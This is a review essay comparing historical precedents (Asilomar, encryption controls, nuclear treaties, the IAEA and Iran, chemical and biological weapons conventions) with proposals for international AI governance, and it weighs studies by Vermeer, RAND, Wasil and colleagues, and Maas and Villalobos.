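Vermeer's history of genetic engineering has two episodes with opposite outcomes. In the first, biologists learned in the early 1970s to join DNA from different organisms, and some worried that a modified microbe might escape and cause cancer in people. Leading scientists stopped their own experiments, and a committee asked colleagues around the world to do the same until they understood the danger better. Researchers in universities and industry complied. In 1975 about 140 people, including lawyers, journalists, officials and five Soviet delegates, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that the work should resume under specific restrictions, which American guidelines soon reflected.

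The other episode concerns CRISPR-Cas9, a much more precise editing tool that scientists developed by 2013. Researchers soon called for a moratorium on changing the DNA of embryos in ways that children would inherit. In 2018 a Chinese scientist did it anyway, trying to make babies resistant to HIV. He broke his country's regulations, and other researchers who knew about the project did not stop him. Prominent scientists called for a worldwide moratorium again in 2019, but others of equal standing said it was unnecessary. Reports from national academies in 2020 and from the World Health Organization in 2021 did not recommend one outright and instead set out conditions for going ahead.

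Vermeer attributes the difference mostly to the size of the group and the nature of the question. The biologists of 1975 were a fairly small community discussing laboratory safety, where evidence and technical precautions can settle disagreements. Heritable editing raised ethical questions, involved more money and more interested parties, and put people's lives directly at stake. Asilomar reached agreement partly because its organisers left the most contentious subjects, biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings, off the agenda.

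This makes Asilomar a less encouraging precedent for an AI pause than it first appears. AI researchers disagree about how serious the risks are, and Vermeer notes that even many people who wrote or signed the 2023 letter promptly ignored the pause it asked for. He says an incident that made catastrophic risk obvious to the public might change this, provided that trusted organisations already existed to turn public concern into rules.

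### Four technologies and four ratings

Vermeer condenses the comparison into a table:

| | Nuclear technology | Genetic engineering | The Internet | Encryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks to safety or security | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Dual use | Yes | No (at the time of Asilomar) | Yes | Yes |
| High barriers to entry | Yes | No | Decreasing over time | No |
| Physical assets that a government can control | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

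The words in brackets come from a footnote, where Vermeer says he is describing biotechnology policy around the time of the Asilomar conference. He adds that lessons from this case need care because both the technology and the threats have changed. He also deliberately separates genetic engineering from biological weapons. Allen and Chan group the two under biotechnology, where civilian and hostile work look alike, so the same field can count as dual-use in their framework but not in Vermeer's.

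The "no" is doubtful even for 1975. While Soviet scientists were joining the consensus at Asilomar, their government was setting up a secret programme to develop weapons using genetic engineering. Few outsiders knew about it, so the rating may fairly describe what the participants believed about the technology. AI regulators will also have to act on beliefs that may turn out to be wrong.

The "no" rating for the Internet's risks has the same weakness. Vermeer bases it on the lack of obvious dangers at the start, and says the risks to safety and national security were largely unforeseen. Cyberattacks on power grids and hospitals came later. The rating would surely have been "yes" if it had been based on the Internet as it was in 2024.

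The last row treats encryption and the Internet differently, although both run on computers. A reasonable explanation is that a government can put pressure on whoever owns the cables and servers that carry Internet traffic, but anyone with an ordinary computer can run a forbidden cipher on it. For AI, it therefore matters a great deal whether dangerous models need special chips or will run on computers people already have at home.

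The comparison has no column for AI, though Vermeer's text would support one, at least for the AI of 2024. He says that AI is dual-use, that many people think it poses a risk of catastrophe, and that the threshold of technology and expertise needed is extremely high. He calls its end products digital but says hardware plays a large part in making them. These ratings would be close to those in the nuclear column, though the last row is uncertain. He left the column out because he thinks AI will take several forms with different features, and that which of them matters most depends on future developments. This is defensible, and more honest than a confident guess. But readers have to supply the missing ratings themselves, so supporters of an inspectorate and opponents of regulation can both cite the study.

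Vermeer's summary is also longer than his table. It names seven characteristics on which the four technologies vary:

- the resources needed to compete in development
- whether the main uses are public or private
- the security risks
- whether people agree about those risks
- whether there are physical assets to control
- whether the technology can support a community with shared interests
- whether public or private governance works best

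The table's four rows are risks, resources, physical assets and dual use, and the last of these partly covers the question of public and private uses. Whether public or private governance works best would not suit a row, because the comparison is supposed to answer that question. But the table also lacks rows for agreement about risks and for a community of shared interests, which Vermeer uses to explain why Asilomar worked and later efforts didn't. A row for agreement would have read roughly "yes" for nuclear technology, "briefly" for encryption, and "yes in 1975, no by 2019" for genetic engineering. Those entries match the outcomes in his histories more closely than any of his four rows do.

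### Three possible futures for AI

Vermeer turns the comparison into advice by describing three ways that AI might develop and naming the precedent that would be useful in each.

| If AI ... | Most useful precedent |
|---|---|
| poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources, and depends on physical assets that authorities can monitor | Nuclear technology |
| poses minimal risks | The Internet |
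| is easy to develop but poses substantial risks | Genetic engineering, with caution about copying the controls on encryption |

For expensive and dangerous AI, Vermeer thinks a body like the IAEA might work, so long as it reassured other countries that they could enjoy the benefits without building their own research programmes. Rivals would need to agree on particular dangers. He thinks accounts of AI catastrophe were less detailed than those of nuclear planners, who could describe how many warheads would fall and what would happen afterwards.

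He observes in a footnote that the same characteristics could describe self-driving cars. Such cars can hurt people, have military uses, cost a lot to develop and are easy for a government to find, yet hardly anyone thinks they need an international inspectorate. The four dimensions can't distinguish a car from a hydrogen bomb because a "yes" on risk covers both a crash and the loss of a city. Whether the nuclear model suits AI depends on how much harm AI could do, which a yes-or-no table leaves out.

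For harmless AI, the advice is that governments could fund promising work that companies neglect, protect privacy, address bias in automated decisions, and otherwise leave standards to private communities. The scenario specifies only the level of risk, so the choice of the Internet as a model depends on one row of the comparison, where the Internet's rating was right only in its early years. According to Vermeer's own account of the Collingridge dilemma, a regulator at that stage may not know that the risks are minimal. The Internet model suits AI that is harmless and will stay so, which means someone has to keep checking that it is still harmless.

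For AI that is cheap and dangerous, Vermeer advises against aggressive controls and recommends relying on bodies that scientists and companies already trust. His American examples are the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards, the National Science Foundation and the National Academies. He suggests the World Health Organization as an international model. These bodies would help developers agree on guidelines, as similar bodies did for biologists.

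### Encryption is the closest match to cheap, dangerous AI

The last verdict differs most from what the table suggests. Suppose that AI turns out to be dangerous, useful to both armies and companies, cheap to develop, and able to run on ordinary computers, with no special hardware to control. Its ratings would be yes, yes, no and no. Encryption has the same four ratings. Genetic engineering and nuclear technology each match on two, and the Internet matches on one.

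Vermeer's opening description of this scenario mentions only low barriers and substantial risks, and encryption and genetic engineering match it equally well on those two rows. But he then discusses the possibility that dangerous models could run on general-purpose hardware, and he has said elsewhere that AI is dual-use, unlike genetic engineering. With those rows filled in, encryption is the closer match.

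He recommends the genetic engineering model mainly because the encryption controls turned out badly. Taking outcomes into account is reasonable, and the encryption case supports the warning well. If AI shares the features that made software impossible to contain in the 1990s, controls on distributing AI software will probably leak too, and in the United States they may run into the same constitutional objections.

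The failure of one approach does not show that another would succeed. There is reason to expect an Asilomar for AI to work only if AI resembles the biology of 1975, and Vermeer lists reasons why it doesn't. Biologists work with cell cultures and human subjects, which are already subject to strict laws, and they broadly agreed that the risks were real. When Vermeer looks for similarities in the commercial setting, such as heavy investment, expectations of enormous benefits and international interest, he compares AI to the editing of human embryos, the part of genetic engineering's history that he counts as a failure.

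The history of encryption contains a better argument for his conclusion. In the years after 1979, the NSA sought agreement with academics and got some of what it wanted. Later, the government relied on export rules that industry hated, and it eventually lost the argument. Comparing two periods of one case avoids having to decide whether encryption is like DNA. The comparison is imperfect because there was little commercial demand for encryption in 1979 and a great deal by 1995, and the earlier agreement might have collapsed under any policy. AI already has that commercial demand, so an agreement on AI would start in conditions more like those of 1995.

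The size of the danger also affects how much the encryption case proves. Vermeer thinks the security risks of encryption were probably smaller than those now discussed for AI. Delaying the spread of a moderately worrying product by several years wasn't worth the lost sales and weak standards. The same delay might be well worth it for a tool that helps people make a pandemic pathogen, if governments used the time to stockpile vaccines and improve detection. But a single determined user who gets round the controls matters far more in that case. The encryption history is therefore strong evidence that controls on software leak, but much weaker evidence that leaky controls aren't worth having.

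### The same bomb in 1946 and 1968

RAND returned to the nuclear precedent in 2025 with *Insights from nuclear history for AI governance*, by Benjamin Boudreaux and three colleagues. According to Hatz, they compare the Baruch Plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They think the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the American proposal for international control, because it seemed intended to make American dominance permanent. The treaty, in their account, became possible once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from stopping other states from getting nuclear weapons. They infer that rivals will not consider an AI proposal fair if it locks in one country's lead. They also think the major powers are unlikely to reach an agreement until they share an idea of what "AI stability" would mean and see a benefit in mutual restraint.

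The 2024 framework would have given nuclear technology the same four ratings in 1946 as in 1968: dangerous, dual-use, hard to develop and dependent on materials that inspectors could find. Yet international control failed in 1946 and succeeded in large part in 1968. The bomb had already killed well over 100,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so vagueness about the danger doesn't explain the 1946 failure either. If Boudreaux and colleagues are right, Vermeer's conditions for an IAEA-like body may be necessary but aren't sufficient, because he gives little weight to whether the powers that have to sign are roughly equal.

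It is unclear how far a theory about two superpowers applies to a technology that companies develop. Mutual vulnerability also came from an arms race that might have killed hundreds of millions of people, and repeating such a race to get a treaty would be too dangerous to recommend.

### Eleven domains for the British government

RAND's broadest comparison, *Strategic competition in the age of AI*, appeared weeks after Vermeer's. Black, Eken and colleagues (2024) wrote it for the UK's Ministry of Defence and Foreign Office about the military use of AI. They had about a month and drew on a literature review and interviews with government, academic and industry experts. One chapter covers eleven domains: nuclear weapons, missiles, conventional forces, biological and chemical weapons, landmines and cluster munitions, the sea, civil aviation, the Internet, social media, cyber and space.

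The chapter by Black and colleagues has no ratings. It describes what states tried in each domain and how it went, which makes its evidence more varied than Vermeer's. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for encounters between their ships, with ways to report and learn from incidents, and diplomats still regard the agreement as a success. The largest military powers stayed out of the landmine ban, which limited its effect. Russia and others blocked a British-led effort at the United Nations to agree on responsible behaviour in space, though the process was useful for bringing in companies and civil society.

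Black and colleagues accept that AI is unlike these precedents in several ways. It is mostly software, private companies lead its development, and it can take part in decisions as well as be the subject of them. They still draw eight lessons from the precedents, including talking to adversaries, encouraging self-restraint, developing verification, and starting with small groups of states where a global agreement is out of reach. They recommend that states first build trust and agree on easy matters, then negotiate formal agreements and check compliance, and that they expect this to take years or decades.

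Some of RAND's evidence doesn't fit this picture. By its account of nuclear weapons, talks between the superpowers in the 1950s mostly got nowhere, and it took the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 to bring about the test ban of 1963. Patient preparation may still have mattered, since a draft had to be ready when leaders suddenly wanted one. A government that applied the lesson of 1962 would have AI agreements ready for the weeks after a bad incident, but none of RAND's eight lessons includes this advice. AI may also change too quickly for negotiators to have decades.

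### A workshop that reasoned backwards from 2045

*Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-day workshop that RAND and the Long Run Institute held in Washington in June 2024 to test another way of using history. It used backcasting rather than ratings or treaties. In backcasting, people imagine themselves in a desirable future and work out how society got there. The twelve participants included business leaders, technologists and two former members of Congress, one from each party.

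Two groups each received a scenario for 2045. In one, a tool for collecting public opinion lets billions of people vote on everything from drinking fountains to treaties. In the other, people with AI enhancements live peacefully beside people without them. In the morning, each group sketched a path to its scenario. Over lunch they heard three case studies from economic history, about machines that displaced workers, booms and crashes around technologies such as electricity, and the American monopolies of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. In the afternoon they revised their paths.

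Lempert and colleagues report that the morning discussions mostly found fault with the scenarios, while the afternoon ones ranged more widely. They suggest that the historical case studies presented over lunch helped broaden the discussion, but acknowledge that they did not formally evaluate this. The workshop design could not have shown it, since people who have spent a morning on a strange scenario may be readier to think broadly in the afternoon even without the case studies. They propose comparing workshops with and without the case studies to test this.

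The precedents prompted participants to raise concerns that are nearly absent from Vermeer's study. They worried that a few companies would control essential AI services, that large companies would shape regulation for their own benefit, and that government would have hardly any source of expert advice outside those companies. These concerns bear directly on Vermeer's plan for cheap and dangerous AI, which relies on public bodies having enough standing and knowledge to bring the private sector to agreement. If nearly all the experts work for the companies, the companies may end up controlling the partnership.

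The workshop also showed, in a small way, that history alone may not produce agreement. Some participants thought regulation had killed innovation in American railways, while others blamed the unions, and a day's discussion was too short to settle the question.

### Comparisons published in 2026

Researchers still compared AI with several precedents in 2026, usually for a narrower purpose than choosing a governance model for AI as a whole. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), on using chips to check compliance with AI rules, follows Vermeer in holding that the right precedent depends on which risks materialise. It adds lessons from the inspection of nuclear and chemical weapons. The nuclear regime took decades to build and still has gaps, while AI's progress leaves much less time. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the stage after training, when people are using a model, with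 finance, pharmaceuticals and aviation. It also cites Vermeer and says that each of its three cases gives part of the answer, as he said of his four.

This conclusion is easy to agree with and hard to disprove, because almost any two things have something in common. It becomes useful only when someone specifies which part of the precedent to adopt. *Beyond Training* does this for aviation, pointing to incident reporting and learning from every failure. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) is vaguer. In a table of lessons from other sectors, the one it draws from the IAEA is that governance should be both coercive and cooperative, which is already true of nearly every government.

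*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) picks nuclear safety, pandemic preparedness and cybersecurity as the most relevant precedents because people in each field decide before a crisis who will call the others together and who can escalate the response. The paper warns that AI harms are harder to recognise than a reactor accident or an outbreak, so the people with those duties may not know when to begin. This is a serious problem for Vermeer's hope that a visible incident would produce agreement, because most people would first have to recognise it as an incident.

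*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) compares efforts to make rules and technical standards compatible across countries. In telecommunications, early definitions and standards proved useful. For nanomaterials, which are made of extremely small particles, regulators had to add them later at considerable cost. Setting definitions and standards early is one practical response to the Collingridge dilemma. Regulators may not yet know whether a new technology is dangerous, but they can still agree on what to call it and how to measure it, which will help if it turns out to be dangerous.

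## Five international security agreements compared by Wasil and co-authors in 2024

Unlike Vermeer, who compared technologies, Wasil and colleagues compared agreements between states. Their five cases are the IAEA, the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear arms, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the Wassenaar Arrangement on export controls, and the Biological Weapons Convention.

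Wasil and colleagues described each case under four headings: its purpose, core powers, governance structure and an instance of non-compliance. These headings cover the agreements rather than the technologies they restrict, so the study has no ratings and no entry for AI. They chose these cases because AI is dual-use and they considered the technologies in the agreements dual-use too. START fits less well because warheads have no civilian use. The study can help someone draft an AI agreement, but it doesn't show whether inspectors could check AI the way they check uranium.

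### What each agreement allows

| Agreement | Began | Who checks compliance | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | 1957 | The agency's inspectors | A board of 35 states, 13 of them chosen for advanced nuclear technology |
| START treaties | 1994 | Each side inspects the other and watches by satellite | A joint commission, by consensus |
| OPCW | 1997 | The organisation's inspectors | A council of 41 states, usually by a two-thirds majority |
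| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Nobody; members exchange information about exports | All members, by consensus |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1975 | Nobody; members send in yearly reports | All members, at periodic conferences |

The first START treaty had the most extensive monitoring. Each country could post inspectors around the clock at certain sites in the other, where they could examine every vehicle large enough to hold a weapon that the treaty limited. New START, which replaced the earlier agreements in 2011, relied instead on periodic visits and data exchanges. Wasil and colleagues suggest that the two countries gave up constant monitoring because it was expensive and they had come to trust each other more.

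On paper, the OPCW's power is nearly as strong. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of another at about 12 hours' notice. The accused state cannot refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the council can stop the inspection. Yet no member asked for one in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, probably because a government that accuses another and finds nothing will look foolish and may face an inspection in return.

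None of the five bodies can impose sanctions. The IAEA and the OPCW can refer a case to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action. Wassenaar's members agree on lists of arms and dual-use goods to control, but each state decides how to control them. The Biological Weapons Convention has a support unit of three full-time staff for 187 member states.

### How members broke them

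In the late 1990s Iran began secret nuclear work. An exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, exposed it in 2002, and the IAEA then inspected and found violations. In 2006 the agency's board reported Iran to the Security Council, which ordered Iran to halt some activities and imposed sanctions when it didn't. A 2015 deal lifted those sanctions in exchange for limits on Iran's nuclear program and close monitoring. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. IAEA reports confirmed that Iran kept to the limits at first, but it later began to exceed them.

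Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013 and kept using chemical weapons. OPCW members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but Russia protected it at the UN Security Council. Inspectors got real cooperation only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024.

In the largest case, the Soviet organisation Biopreparat employed more than 50,000 people from 1973 to 1991, produced anthrax and smallpox in enormous quantities, and prepared some agents for delivery by intercontinental missile. Western governments learned how big the programme was from two defectors, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992.

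After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia blocked updates to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists, and other members had to coordinate new export controls outside the arrangement. They could not expel Russia, because the rules contain no procedure for it and every decision needs consensus. Wasil and colleagues classify this as non-compliance, but a member that withholds its consent is mostly using a right the rules give it. Inspectors would not have helped, because the problem was the consensus requirement.

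Russia also stopped American inspections under New START in August 2022. The United States formally accused it of non-compliance the following January, and a month later Russia suspended its participation, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both governments said they would still respect the treaty's limits on warheads and delivery systems.

### New START ended in February 2026

Wasil and colleagues warned that New START would lapse in 2026 without new negotiations, and it did. The treaty allowed one extension of up to five years, which the United States and Russia had used in 2021. When it expired, UN Secretary-General António Guterres (2026), in *Statement by the Secretary-General*, said that the two largest nuclear arsenals had no binding limits for the first time in more than half a century.

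Lewis and Stein's arms control podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked about a successor to the treaty. Six months later, the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) (roughly, "How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good") described no such talks. Moscow had offered to keep the main limits, while Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. In November the leaders of all three countries met in Shenzhen. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks.

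The inspections had ended because of the war in Ukraine, which had nothing to do with whether either side was hiding warheads. A crisis over Taiwan, for example, could disrupt an AI agreement between the United States and China in the same way. Still, for three years after Russia's suspension, both governments said they were keeping to limits that neither could fully check. Satellites could still observe silos and submarines in port, so each side probably had a fair idea of how many launchers the other had, but knew less about how many warheads they carried.

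### The IAEA lost track of Iran's uranium

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that morning, and the United States later joined in. The agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

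Iran suspended cooperation later that month under a law passed by its parliament. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) attributes the suspension to the agency's failure to condemn the attacks. Cooperation had partly recovered by that November, when the IAEA (2025) reported that its inspectors had returned to Iran and visited many of the undamaged facilities. A second war began in February 2026. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors saw only the Bushehr power station in the quarter before the board's November 2026 meeting.

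The main worry is 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% used in weapons. The IAEA's director general has said it could be enough for up to ten bombs. Inspectors are supposed to verify such material every month but have not done so since the bombing, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

Iran and the Western powers disagree about who is responsible for the suspension of inspections. Najafi (2026), in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, argued as Iran's ambassador that the attacks had made safe access impossible and that the law of treaties excuses a state in such circumstances. He added that the agency had withdrawn its own inspectors first. The UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), a statement on behalf of four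 Western states, replied that no technical or safety reason now keeps inspectors out and that nothing can suspend Iran's safeguards obligations. Both sides agree that the bombing interrupted the inspections, and the head of the IAEA (2025) had called the suspension inevitable.

In September 2026 the board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) described sanctions as unlikely because Russia and China, which voted against the report, can veto them.

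### Is verification essential?

The first lesson Wasil and colleagues draw is that verification, meaning inspection or monitoring to check that parties keep to an agreement, is essential. They credit the IAEA, the OPCW and START with effective inspections, and blame Soviet violations of the Biological Weapons Convention on its lack of inspections.

The five cases support a weaker conclusion, that routine inspections did not uncover the breaches studied. Exiles exposed Iran's secret nuclear sites, and defectors exposed Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program. Syria's chemical attacks were evident from their victims, and Russia openly obstructed both New START and the Wassenaar Arrangement. Members broke agreements with and without inspectors, but the study looked for a case of non-compliance in each agreement, so it was almost certain to find this.

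Inspections helped after the tip in 2002 because the IAEA had staff, legal authority and a procedure for turning an accusation into an official finding. The convention had none of these when Pasechnik defected in 1989, so Britain and the United States had to arrange visits to Soviet laboratories privately. The visits petered out in the 1990s with many questions unanswered. Inspectors also produced the figure of 440.9 kilograms, which is how the world knows the amount of uranium it has lost track of. These are good reasons to want verification in an AI agreement, but they don't show that an agreement without it is worthless.

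Agreements of other kinds suggest that it need not be. The ban on blinding lasers has mostly held without inspectors. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, relies on governments to report their own figures, restricts trade with states outside the treaty, and helps poorer members pay for substitutes. It is among the most successful treaties in history, but it has had a serious breach. In 2018, scientists who sample the atmosphere noticed that emissions of one banned gas were rising. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Scientists could detect the breach without any treaty inspector visiting a factory because the gas was measurable from far away.

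The Montreal Protocol is an easier case than advanced AI because states had less to gain from cheating. But all five of Wasil and colleagues' cases are security agreements, and security is where rivals fear one another most, so a study of those agreements alone can't separate the effect of inspections from the effect of rivalry.

It is also unclear what caused what. The Biological Weapons Convention may lack inspections because biology is hard to inspect. Experts began looking for ways to verify it in 1991, and the United States rejected the resulting protocol in 2001. Wasil and colleagues give two reasons for the rejection, in different places. One is that inspections would have exposed companies' proprietary information, and the other is that they would not have worked, because a cheating country could still have hidden work in laboratories it did not have to declare.

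The two reasons have different implications for AI. If confidentiality was the obstacle, engineers might design checks that reveal less. If the inspections could not have worked even with goodwill, it matters whether inspecting AI development is more like inspecting a reactor or a small laboratory. As with Allen and Chan's ratings, the answer probably differs before and after a model has spread.

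### What a gap in monitoring costs

The Iranian case suggests another difference between AI and uranium, which is that AI models can be copied. If inspectors return to Isfahan, they can weigh the uranium there, compare it with 440.9 kilograms, and say how much is missing, though some may be under rubble. If inspectors lost access to a data centre for 17 months, they could later count its chips in the same way, but they couldn't tell whether its models had been copied, because copying leaves the original unchanged. An interruption would therefore do more harm to an AI agreement that depends on guarding model weights than it has done to the nuclear one, and drafters might do better to rely on counting hardware.

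Even with perfect monitoring, the world would only have learned sooner that Iran was breaking its commitments. Wasil and colleagues recognise this in the body of the paper, where they add a sixth lesson, that enforcement is difficult and often depends on other institutions, but they leave it out of the five in their summary. Events since 2024 make this lesson look like the best supported of the six.

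The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006 and again in 2026. Sanctions followed the first report. After the second, the Arms Control Association expected no action because Russia and China opposed the referral (*IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). The inspectorate and the procedure were the same, but the permanent members' attitude had changed. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, are permanent members, so either could veto action against itself if an AI inspectorate reported it to the Council.

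Enforcement between the two sides would have to work as it did under START, where each side's remedy for a violation was to stop complying itself. This works only if the side that was cheated has time to respond, so an AI agreement would need limits low enough that a violator would take many months to gain a decisive lead. Setting the limits that low matters at least as much as how good the inspectors are.

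### The other four lessons

Wasil and colleagues observe that agreements tend to give technologically advanced states extra seats while keeping places for each region, as the IAEA and the OPCW do. The cases are more informative about voting rules. Consensus paralysed Wassenaar, whereas the IAEA's board could censure Iran over Russian and Chinese objections. An AI body could let a majority establish the facts even if it needed broader agreement to act on them. Reserved seats also have a drawback. Hatz reports the criticism that clubs of advanced states may deepen the divide between them and everyone else, a criticism long made of the nuclear regime.

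The lesson on transparency and secrecy is based on the failed biological protocol and Wassenaar's disputes over what to control. There is now stronger evidence from Iran. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that Tehran had complained to the IAEA about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and had stressed the need to keep the agency's information confidential. An adversary had just bombed Iran, so it had an obvious reason to worry about who learns where its facilities are. Governments would have the same worry about data centres, and would also worry about theft of the models inside. Hatz describes a 2024 study by Jeffrey Ding of American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety. The study found that sharing the more complex safety technologies took a great deal of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

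Most of the evidence for the lesson on adapting to new technology comes from failures. New START struggled with hypersonic weapons, and the Biological Weapons Convention struggled with synthetic biology. Wassenaar has a yearly process for updating its lists, but any one member can block a change. The chemical weapons treaty is slightly more encouraging. In 2019, a year after an attack with a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, its members agreed to add that family of chemicals to the treaty's control lists. This was the first such change in 22 years, so it is a poor model for a technology that changes every few months. Wasil and colleagues recommend that an AI institution employ strong technical staff, and suggest that good people may prefer an organisation with a more inspiring purpose than policing.

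Sharing benefits might give states a reason to join an AI agreement, as the IAEA does by helping members use nuclear energy and the OPCW does by supporting peaceful chemistry. But the states that most need to sign already have the best AI, so shared applications would attract only other states. The 2015 Iran deal is a better test of whether benefits work than either organisation's assistance programme. Iran accepted tight limits in exchange for sanctions relief, and cut back its compliance after the United States took the relief away. Benefits can persuade a state to accept limits, at least for a while, but the state has to believe they will continue.

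### Later comparisons of treaties

Research on AI agreements has continued to rely on nuclear precedents. Hatz, whose review includes the study by Wasil and colleagues, thinks nuclear models dominate proposals about catastrophic risk and international security. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* discusses nuclear and chemical inspections that Wasil and colleagues had already covered. A comparison with treaties on trade, the environment or public health is still the most likely to show whether inspections are necessary.

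Hatz's review includes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, an adaptation of nuclear deterrence that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025. Rival powers would be able to attack one another's critical AI infrastructure, and that threat would discourage any of them from racing to dominate the world with superintelligent AI. People might want this in addition to inspections, to penalize states that cheat. But the attack on Iran caused inspectors to lose their access to the bombed sites and their knowledge of the uranium, and Iran now cites the threat of further strikes as its reason for refusing to discuss the inspectors' return.

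## The 2023 survey of seven models for international AI institutions

In 2023, Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos of the Institute for Law & AI published *International AI Institutions*, a survey of 49 proposals for new international AI bodies. It sorts the proposals into seven models according to what each body would do. For each model, it also lists the existing institutions that writers on AI usually cite, 35 in total, and 24 more that these writers had mostly neglected. The neglected institutions include the OPCW and the small unit that supports the Biological Weapons Convention, both of which Wasil and colleagues examined a year later in their study of existing agreements.

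Maas and Villalobos used "institution" loosely, to cover formal organisations such as the World Health Organization, treaty secretariats with a handful of staff, and informal groups such as the G7.

### Five approaches to governing AI across borders

Creating an institution is only one way to govern AI internationally. Maas and Villalobos distinguish five approaches:

1. A country regulates AI at home and relies on the effects abroad. American export controls on chips work this way, as do EU rules that foreign companies follow in order to sell in Europe.
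2. States apply existing international law, such as the laws of war, on the view that it already covers AI.
3. States adapt existing organisations, for instance by giving the G20 a committee on AI.
4. States create new institutions modelled on older ones.
5. States create institutions of a wholly new kind. One idea is a regulatory market, in which private regulators compete to oversee AI companies under government licence.

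The survey deals mainly with new institutions modelled on older ones, plus a few wholly new designs. It therefore cannot show whether a new institution would work better than the other approaches, and Maas and Villalobos did not claim that it could. They chose the subject because new bodies might cope better with a novel technology, and because governments and AI companies seemed unusually open to the idea in 2023. They also warned that people who want to copy an organisation founded decades ago may underestimate how much has changed. States now tend to extend existing rules or adapt existing organisations, and the United States increasingly prefers non-binding agreements to treaties.

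Maas (2024) gave a reason why old models still matter in *Crafting International Institutions for Advanced AI*, a talk from the following spring. Research on international organisations suggests that states usually design new ones by copying older ones with similar members and tasks, because this saves effort and reduces uncertainty. If that holds for AI, the precedents people cite now could shape the voting rules and powers of a future AI institution.

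He also gave examples of badly timed law. In the 1950s lawyers debated a treaty on the centre of the Earth, and later a global regime for controlling the weather, and the world has managed without either. But he thought the failure of the Baruch Plan in the 1940s had delayed effective governance of nuclear weapons by decades. A government can't easily tell in advance whether it is acting too early or too late.

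### Seven models and their best-known examples

| Model | What such a body does | Best-known example |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | Establishes what scientists agree on and informs policymakers | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) |
| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | Helps states agree on how to respond | The yearly conferences under the UN climate convention |
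| Coordination of policy and regulation | Aligns national rules and sometimes checks them | World Trade Organization |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Prevents dangerous production, spread or use | IAEA |
| Stabilisation and emergency response | Gives warnings and limits the damage | Financial Stability Board |
| International joint research | Pools money and scientists for a shared project | CERN, the European particle physics laboratory |
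| Distribution of benefits and access | Brings a technology to people who lack it | Gavi, which funds vaccines for poorer countries |

**Scientific consensus-building** bodies review the research and leave policy to governments. France and Canada wanted an AI version of the IPCC in 2018, but their initiative became the Global Partnership on AI, a forum for cooperation among governments and experts. In 2023 Geoff Mulgan and others proposed a Global AI Observatory to keep a standard database of incidents and a register of important AI systems, and to publish a yearly report. A researcher named Roberts raised the objection most specific to the IPCC precedent, which was that almost two decades of international scientific assessments had preceded the IPCC. AI had nothing comparable, and scientists agreed less about some of its risks.

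**Political consensus-building and norm-setting.** Erdélyi and Goldsmith proposed an International AI Organisation in a neutral country, which would start informally and issue non-binding guidance. Critics see a trade-off between breadth and depth. A body with many members is slow and may agree only on uncontroversial points, while a small group of allies would probably leave out China.

Maas and Villalobos cite the Lysøen Declaration of 1998, in which Canada and Norway started a network that grew to eleven states, as their favourable example of a small club. They credit it with a large influence, including on the treaty banning landmines. But states signed that treaty in December 1997, some months before the declaration, so the network can't have brought it about. The same governments may have been behind both. Since the ban never bound the largest military powers, a club of enthusiasts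 may not be able to restrain the leading AI powers either.

**Coordination of policy and regulation.** Robert Trager and others proposed another International AI Organization, which would check whether a country's own regulator met international standards. Member states would restrict trade with countries that failed, and with countries whose products contained AI from a failing country. Companies would have to reveal their secrets only to their own government, which makes the plan less intrusive than international inspection. Ho and colleagues worry that a coordinating body might write standards too slowly and struggle to get states to join.

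The trade penalty may also be harder to enforce against the country with the best AI. Excluding that country's AI would be expensive for the other members, unlike excluding a small country's, so they might well overlook its failure to meet the certification standards.

Maas and Villalobos also cite von Ingersleben's finding that American and Chinese engineers readily work together on technical AI standards, while their governments are much less willing to cooperate on ethical ones. This suggests that a coordinating body should start with measurement and testing.

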